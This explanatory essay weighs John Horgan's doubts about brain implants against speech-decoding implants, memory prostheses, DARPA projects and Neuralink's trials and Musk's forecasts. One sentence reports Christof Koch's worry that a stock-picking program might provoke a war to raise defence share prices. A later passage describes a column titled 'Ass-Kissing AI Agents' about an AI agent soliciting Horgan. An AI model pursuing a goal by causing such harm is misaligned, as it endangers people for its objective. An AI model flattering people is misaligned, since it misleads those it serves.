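Horgan (2005) interviewed Richard Andersen, a neuroscientist at Caltech, in *The Bionic Age Begins*, which Discover published in October 2005, the same month as the Delgado profile. Horgan asked whether implants could reveal the thoughts of people too paralysed to speak. Andersen proposed to put electrodes in a speech area, ask the patient to think of different words and record how the cells fired for each. A computer could then compare new signals with these recordings and send the matching word to a speech synthesiser. "I think it's doable," he said. Horgan objected that the signals for a word might keep changing. Andersen answered that the brain's flexibility helped, since his monkeys had got better at such tasks over a couple of months.

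Modern speech implants work much as Andersen proposed, except that the database holds phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, instead of whole words. When the patient tries to speak, electrodes in the speech motor cortex pick up the commands meant for the muscles. A decoder program trained on the patient's brain signals estimates every 80 milliseconds which of the 39 English phonemes the patient is trying to produce. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words.

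Two teams showed in 2023 that this could be fast. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports that one reached 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and the other 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000. Natural conversation runs at about 160. The second system, tested on one participant, had a word error rate of 23.8 percent, according to *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026).

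Accuracy improved a year later with Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons implanted 256 electrodes in his brain. With a 50-word vocabulary, the system got 0.44 percent of words wrong, according to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026). With a 125,000-word vocabulary, the error rate was 9.8 percent at first and later averaged 2.5 percent. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024) reports that he used the system in conversation for more than 248 hours over 32 weeks.

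Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* that Harrell went on to use the system for nearly two years, including more than 3,800 hours at home. He produced 1.96 million words with it, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. With his alternatives, an expert interpreter or a head-controlled mouse, he communicated fewer than seven words a minute.

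When Harrell repeated sentences from a screen, the best decoder got 99.2 percent of words right. In everyday use, he rated 53.3 percent of sentences completely correct, repaired another 12.9 percent and called 26.1 percent mostly correct. He judged strictly, counting "cat" instead of "cats" as an error, and he often ran several sentences together. But Card and colleagues acknowledge that free conversation was not consistently as accurate as the prompted tests. Their study also had only one participant, and his wires ran through the scalp, a drawback Delgado had complained of in the 1960s.

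For the decoder, the researchers divided the recordings into 20-millisecond steps, then counted the spikes and measured the signal power at each electrode. Within one step, 010101 and 100011 would give the same count, even though the spikes come at different times. The brain may still use such differences in timing, but a computer can recognise attempted speech without them.

Because people differ, developers still have to collect data from every patient, which Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* calls a major barrier to making the devices widely available. Harrell's signals also drifted slowly over time, and his decoder continuously adjusted to them. On three of his four electrode arrays, patterns of speech-related activity from days more than 18 months apart had a similarity score above 0.6, where 1 would mean they were identical.

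This decoder is much like the dictionary McNaughton described, which would work for only one person and need constant revision. He thought such a dictionary was the most anyone could hope for, and it was enough for speech, with 256 electrodes rather than a recording of every neuron. Speech is unusually easy to decode, however, because it has a small set of sounds and researchers can put a sentence on a screen and know what the patient is trying to say. A memory of someone's grandmother has no comparable set of units, and researchers have no text to check the translation against.

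The same group at the University of California, Davis, has since worked on turning brain signals directly into a voice, which can carry tone as well as words. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reported a delay of 10 milliseconds and said that 94 percent of words were intelligible in a reanalysis. A 58-year-old trained singer who had lost her voice to ALS could sing a scale. Outside experts still wanted tests in real time.

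### Inner speech

Trying to speak is a kind of movement, so these results might tell us little about thought. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity from four people with severe speech impairments as they said sentences silently in their heads. They found that inner speech produced patterns like those of attempted speech, only weaker.

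Three participants tested a decoder in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, it got 14, 24 and 33 percent of the words wrong. Two of them also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates from 26 to 54 percent. Accuracy was far lower than for attempted speech, but well above chance.

The team then looked for words that nobody had asked the participants to say. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers in the decoder's output tended to rise as they counted. Andersen had assured Horgan that reading thoughts "would require cooperation". These participants had cooperated in training the decoder, but they were not trying to transmit the numbers. When the researchers asked them to think about something, such as a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish. The researchers did not publish the decoded sentences because they could not tell whether the output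 matched the participants' thoughts. They also built a lock that opens only when the user thinks of a keyword.

In 2004 Horgan wrote that brain chips might never let people learn a language instantly or hold a "mental telephone" conversation "simply by thinking about talking". Only the second is now partly possible. Decoders can turn a person's brain activity into a crude form of speech, which a friend can hear in a synthesised voice. The claim that translation requires general rules of neural coding is therefore false for words that a person tries to say or says inwardly. The decoders barely affect Horgan's argument about thoughts that never take the form of words.

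### Writing to memory

Being able to read brain signals also doesn't show how to put knowledge into a brain. Andersen was more cautious about this in 2005, saying that sending information from one mind to another was "complicated" because it required stimulation. He thought, though, that people might learn to interpret the signals as cochlear implant users do. He told Scientific American in another article, "We know very little about brain circuits for higher cognition."

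Berger's memory chips are the most direct attempt. By 2004 he had tested them only in slices of rat brain, but he predicted that they might one day help soldiers learn complex fighting procedures instantly. He conceded that the chips could not identify a particular memory. They imitated how CA3, one part of the hippocampus, turns its input into firing in the next part, CA1. A computer model based on recordings predicted how CA1 should fire, and the chip stimulated it to match. If the tissue between the two parts was damaged, the chip could in principle replace it.

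*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* recounts how the approach later moved from rodents to monkeys and people. One experiment in rats appears to contradict McNaughton. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, researchers recorded patterns from trained rats and used them to stimulate the hippocampus of other rats that had never faced the task's long delays. The recipients remembered better, but the stimulation may have improved their ability to store information in general rather than given them the donors' memories. If so, the patterns need not match from one rat to another.

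The first human trial, in 2018, reinforced the activity that accompanied successful remembering, whatever the patient was looking at. It did not try to write particular contents into memory either. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a review from August 2026, reports that patterns derived from a patient's own successful trials worked significantly better than random stimulation of equal strength and frequency. This supports Berger's view that a model can be useful without fully explaining memory.

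Roeder, She and colleagues, including Berger, tried to be more specific in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024). Their 14 patients already had electrodes in the hippocampus because of epilepsy. Each patient looked at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles while the researchers recorded the neurons. The team then calculated a pattern for each category in each patient and removed whatever the categories had in common. In a later session, they stimulated the hippocampus with the "animal" pattern while the patient looked at an animal, did the same for the other categories, and then tested which pictures the patient recognised.

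Stimulation significantly changed memory in 22.4 percent of the combinations of patient and category, and gains outnumbered losses by almost two to one. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, memory changed in 37.9 percent of combinations, with more than four gains for every loss. These effects are real and might matter to someone with dementia. But Roeder and colleagues admit that their codes had low accuracy, and only five patients received random stimulation for comparison, on a limited number of trials. This makes it hard to tell how much the match between pattern and category contributed.

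The patients were also looking at each picture when the current came on, and the implant made them more or less likely to remember it. This fits Delgado's view that stimulation modifies abilities people already have. Nothing in the trial resembles giving a patient the memory of a picture they had never seen, let alone a language. Horgan's argument still holds for writing new knowledge into the brain. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a review published in May 2026, describes memory prostheses as "still largely exploratory" because scientists do not fully understand how human memory works.

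## Could implants such as Neuralink's help people keep up with AI?

Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes brain-computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain signals into commands for a computer. It tests them on people with severe disabilities, but Musk wants healthy people to have them too, because he thinks AI will leave people behind unless they get a faster link to computers. Horgan has written little about Neuralink, but in 2017 he answered a similar argument from Christof Koch, the neuroscientist whose remarks had made Horgan doubt that anyone would soon decipher the neural code.

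### Musk's argument

Musk explained his reasoning to the blogger Tim Urban, who published it on Wait But Why in 2017. According to Musk, people are already cyborgs, because they can look up almost anything on a phone and being without it feels "like missing limb syndrome". But the connection is slow, he says, because people have to send information to a computer through a "tiny straw", by speaking or moving their fingers. Musk thinks output has even got slower, since people who used to type with ten fingers now use two thumbs. He expects an implant to improve the connection "by many orders of magnitude".

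Musk also thinks an implant would convey more meaning than speech. A speaker compresses a concept into a few words, and the listener has to guess what the words left out. He thinks two people with implants could exchange the concept itself. A computer could then become a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system (which handles emotion) and the cortex. AI would be part of people, so they would not have to compete with it. Musk still argues this way. In January 2026, Olson (2026) reported in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* that he planned to make more implants that year so that humans could keep pace with superintelligent AI.

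MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* offers some support for Musk, though it otherwise dismisses his plans. It points out that brain-computer interfaces work better when the computer finishes what the user has started. For example, someone using brain signals can type the first few letters of a word and let software add the rest, or tell a robotic arm where to go and let the computer control the movement. An implant might therefore be useful even if it picked up only part of a thought, because an AI could complete it.

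The claim about speed is weaker. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that people take in and give out only about 10 bits of information a second, roughly the speed of talking, whatever medium they use. If so, the limit is in the brain, and a faster connection won't help. Urban's own post includes a graph by the neuroscientist Moran Cerf that puts thinking at 30 bits a second. The two figures suggest that a perfect link would make communication about three times faster, which would be welcome, but less than a tenfold gain. Musk could answer that such figures leave out the richness of a thought before it becomes words, though nobody has built a decoder that can read such thoughts.

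Existing implants are also slower than speech. The speech decoder helped Casey Harrell, the ALS patient, enormously because his alternatives were so slow. But it runs at about a third of the pace of ordinary conversation, so it would slow a healthy person down.

### Koch's crash program

In 2017 Koch, who directed the Allen Institute for Brain Science, wrote a Wall Street Journal essay called "To Keep Up With AI, We'll Need High-Tech Brains". Horgan quoted it at length in his November 2017 column for Scientific American. Koch doubted that magnetic stimulation from outside the skull would be enough. To boost brain power, he wrote, "we need to directly listen to and control individual neurons", which for now requires surgery. He called for a "crash program" to develop safe, cheap, reliable and long-lasting implants.

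Koch hoped future implants could let people pick up "novel skills and facts without even trying", and he thought links between neurons might join two or more brains into a single conscious mind. He was also seriously worried about AI. A year earlier he had told Horgan that automation could put 3.5 million drivers out of work, and that a stock-picking program might provoke a war to raise the price of defence shares.

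Horgan replied that Delgado and Robert Heath would have loved the proposal. He imagined them saying that with more money they would already have delivered a "neuro-utopia". The reply is partly a joke, and it is a weak argument, since a proposal isn't wrong because two notorious researchers would have liked it. It reminds readers that the promises are old, but it is unfair to Delgado, who had told Horgan in 2005 that he didn't think stimulation could suddenly teach anyone a language.

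Horgan also warned that criminals who hack phones and laptops might hack brains, and that implants would give Big Brother "the ultimate form of mind-reading and mind-control". This is a reason not to want implants, but it is in tension with his view that the technology is a long way off. The danger is real but falls far short of total control. Hackers couldn't write a belief into someone's brain if scientists can't, but they might interfere more crudely. Delgado made a man clench his fist against his will without knowing the neural code, and someone who took over a patient's stimulator might do similar harm. Implants that only record can also threaten privacy, because decoders have picked up numbers that people were counting silently.

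Horgan's main reply was that scientists were "nowhere close" to enhancing the brain as Koch envisaged, because they hadn't cracked the neural code. He cited Koch himself, who had told him more than a dozen years earlier that the code was almost certainly not as "simple and as universal as the genetic code", and that there might be no universal principle at all.

Judging by the memory and speech implants tested since, this reply still holds against Koch's hope of effortless learning but is weaker against the idea that implants could help people get words out faster. Urban agreed that "we actually don't know how to talk to neurons", and compared existing decoders to translation software that swaps words between two dictionaries without understanding either language. But he expected machine learning to find the patterns, because humans would never decipher the signals of a million neurons by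 themselves.

Horgan's reply also doesn't settle whether governments should pay for the research. Not knowing how the brain encodes information is a good reason to study it, and better electrodes might help. Horgan instead questioned Koch's motives, suggesting that Koch wanted a grand justification for the BRAIN Initiative, a federal program that funds his institute. Even if that were true, it would have no bearing on whether implants can work.

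### Cyborg warriors

Horgan wrote about military uses of brain implants in his Scientific American column *Are Cyborg Warriors a Good Idea?* It dates from about early 2019, judging by the order of his columns on the magazine's website. He drew on an Atlantic article by Michael Joseph Gross and a New Yorker article by Raffi Khatchadourian about research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

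DARPA's official aim was to help disabled veterans control computers and artificial limbs. According to Gross, it also wanted to improve healthy soldiers, and what it learned from healing "makes way for enhancement". Horgan wrote that, in principle, soldiers with brain chips could steer weapons by thought, communicate without speaking and upload large databases instantly. Other people might also read or control their minds.

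The column's main example shows how far the technology was from helping people keep up with AI. Jan Scheuermann, who was paralysed by a neurodegenerative disorder, had an implant from a team led by Andrew Schwartz of the University of Pittsburgh. In 2012 she used it to move a robotic arm and try to feed herself a chocolate bar, which she had long wanted to do, but she managed only a nibble before the arm jerked the bar away. Khatchadourian blamed such unreliability on electrodes that constantly shift in the soft tissue of the cortex. The researchers later removed the implant because the skin was pulling back from the port in her skull, which put her at risk of a "deadly brain infection".

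Before they removed it, another DARPA contractor, the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, had her fly a simulated F-35 fighter with her thoughts. DARPA was thrilled and ordered more such experiments. Schwartz considered them stunts with little medical purpose, and he and the agency stopped working together. DARPA later funded a program called Mind Flight, in which patients steer one or more drones.

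The simulator experiment was an impressive demonstration that signals for moving a limb can control something quite different, but it is weak evidence that implants could enhance soldiers. A pilot with working hands gains nothing from an implant unless it is faster or more accurate than a control stick, and Horgan reports no such comparison. The implant would also have to keep working, and Gross wrote that electrodes in the brain fail after a few months or years.

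Horgan suspected that "second-rate researchers" had conned "second-rate Pentagon program managers" into thinking that science fiction was about to come true. He admitted that he hoped he was right, because he feared a new arms race. But he conceded that a breakthrough "could be around the corner", since experts had thought cochlear implants impossible until they worked.

At the end of the column, Horgan printed a letter from a reader, Julius Madey, that casts doubt on this comparison. Madey, who worked as a biomedical engineer at a vision research institute from 1967 to 1976, wrote that electrode arrays touching brain tissue shift and degrade over time, and that cochlear implants were "a rather different animal". Cochlear implants stimulate a nerve outside the brain, so their success is limited evidence that an implant in the cortex will last.

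### What Horgan has said about Neuralink

Horgan mentions Neuralink once in the cyborg column. Citing Gross, he writes that Facebook, Google and Neuralink were funding neurotechnology and hiring former DARPA researchers. He does not assess Neuralink's implants there.

In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, a 2020 interview, Horgan asked the philosopher Susan Schneider whether Koch was right that people should get implants to keep up with machines. Schneider answered that for companies such as Neuralink, "your brain and body is an arena for future profit", and that without legal safeguards they could sell people's thoughts to the highest bidder. She also worried that people would feel pressure to get implants to stay competitive at work or college. This is a serious problem for the idea of keeping up. If implants worked and most people had them, anyone who refused one would fall behind, so the choice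 would not really be free.

Horgan seems to have added little since. His list of columns from January 2023 to March 2026 includes many titles about AI but none that mention Neuralink or brain implants. In an interview with Flux (2026), he brought up Musk as an example of the rich patrons who support science for profit and power.

Horgan told Flux that he hates AI, that it is catastrophic for human inquiry and that it will make people dumber. He softened slightly in *Okay, AI Is Cool. But I Still Loathe It*, from July 2026. He had started learning the mathematics behind machine learning and found it gripping, and ChatGPT had helped his son fix a dump truck. But he still feared that AI's net effects would be catastrophic. *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life*, from that September, describes how an AI agent called Wren emailed him, offering to check a scientific dispute for $30. He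 was impressed by the email but not by the business behind it.

Musk worries that superintelligent machines will outpace humans, but Horgan dismisses the idea of superintelligent robots destroying humanity as "sci-fi bullshit" and worries about "rich, powerful humans using AI to become more rich and powerful". If Horgan is right, an implant from a company owned by one of the world's richest men offers little protection. That conclusion follows easily from his views, but he doesn't appear to have drawn it himself.

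### Neuralink's trials

Neuralink's first patient was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident at a lake in 2016. Vance describes the operation in *The Merge*. In Phoenix on 28 January 2024, a surgeon removed a disc of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot inserted very fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. The implant is about the size of a quarter and sends its signals to a computer wirelessly. Before the operation, Arbaugh had to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth. Now he moves a cursor by thinking about where it should go, and can browse the web, send texts and play chess and video games.

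In the weeks after the operation, some of the threads pulled out of his brain and his control of the cursor got worse. Neuralink disclosed the problem in May 2024 and said it had restored his performance by changing the software. The implant has no port through the scalp, so it avoids the danger that ended Scheuermann's trial. But its threads still moved, a problem Khatchadourian and Madey had described with earlier electrodes.

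In Vance's account, Arbaugh's implant reads signals about movement and uses them to control a computer. Any AI he consults is still on the screen, and he has to read its answers like everyone else. This doesn't support Vance's claim that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain" while other people talk to it through chat windows.

The number of patients has grown quickly. Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* reports that Neuralink had put implants in 12 people by September 2025 and had 10,000 more on a waiting list. By late November 2026, the company had more than 30 participants. Bradford Smith, the first participant with ALS, types using his brain signals. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* shows that the second recipient, Alex, has written on a whiteboard with a robotic arm.

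On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin LINK, which it called the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is a late-stage test whose results a company can use to seek permission to sell its device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the agency approved the trial but not the implant. In the announcement, Neuralink said that people with ALS might be eligible, but it did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would last.

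Neuralink is also running a trial that tries to turn brain signals into words for people with severe speech impairments. A video of one participant with ALS, speaking to his wife in a recreation of his own voice, had drawn millions of views by early October 2026. Zarchin (2026), in *השבב של מאסק החזיר לחולה ALS את הקול*, pointed out that university laboratories had been decoding speech for years and that a patient in California had used such a system at home for more than two years. He thought the real test would take years. A short video can't show how often a decoder gets words wrong, or whether it will still work after the electrodes have been in the brain for a long time.

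The company's vision project is closer to what Koch had in mind, because it would send information into the brain. Neuralink has put a visual implant in a blind cat called Kaya and lists a human trial as upcoming. Stimulating the visual cortex is an old idea. Madey recalled that during his years at the institute, a colleague was interested in implants by a researcher named Brindley that made people see phosphenes, or spots of light. Even if Neuralink's implant works much better, it would restore a sense, which is far from giving someone new knowledge.

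### The forecasts

In 2017 Musk said that healthy people could be getting implants as computer interfaces within eight to ten years, between 2025 and 2027. He imagined a routine procedure for any consumer who wanted one. Stanford's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse* describes a sleek white surgical chair that Neuralink designed for 30-minute operations. But every human trial on the company's website is for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe vision impairment, and there is no sign that Neuralink has put an implant in a healthy person. The forecast will almost certainly prove wrong, because the company's first pivotal trial has only just been approved.

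MIT Technology Review had predicted this. It compared Neuralink with NeuroPace, a company founded in 1997 to make an implant that detects and stops epileptic seizures. Regulators approved that device, which was for patients with a serious illness, in 2013, 16 years after the company was founded. At the same pace, Neuralink would get its first approval in about 2032. The magazine knew of only one healthy person with a brain implant, a scientist who had the operation in Central America to do research on himself and suffered life-threatening complications. Healthy people have much less to gain from an implant than Arbaugh, so regulators would want much stronger evidence that it was safe.

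In his 2004 article for Discover, Horgan reported that Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected people to be doing thought-activated web searches by 2020. Arbaugh can now search the web by moving a cursor with his thoughts, so the forecast, taken literally, was about four years too early. If Brooks meant that most people would search this way, he was wrong.

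The sceptics also underestimated some of the progress to come. When MIT Technology Review dismissed Musk's plans, the record for typing with a brain implant was eight words a minute. Within six years, implants that decode speech were almost ten times as fast. Implants for healthy people, however, have made little progress. Shortly before the article, Facebook had promised a cap that would read out 100 words a minute within two years, but it later gave up on the project.

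AI has advanced even faster since Horgan wrote these columns, which gives people more reason to want to merge with it. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to put off having children until Neuralink or something similar can make them smarter, according to Olson. AI has also made decoders better, as Urban expected, by helping them guess which words a patient is trying to say. But it hasn't made brain surgery safe enough for healthy people or led to a way to write knowledge into a brain. And if Hoel is right that people can handle only about 10 bits a second, a faster AI linked to a brain will just be idle more of the time.
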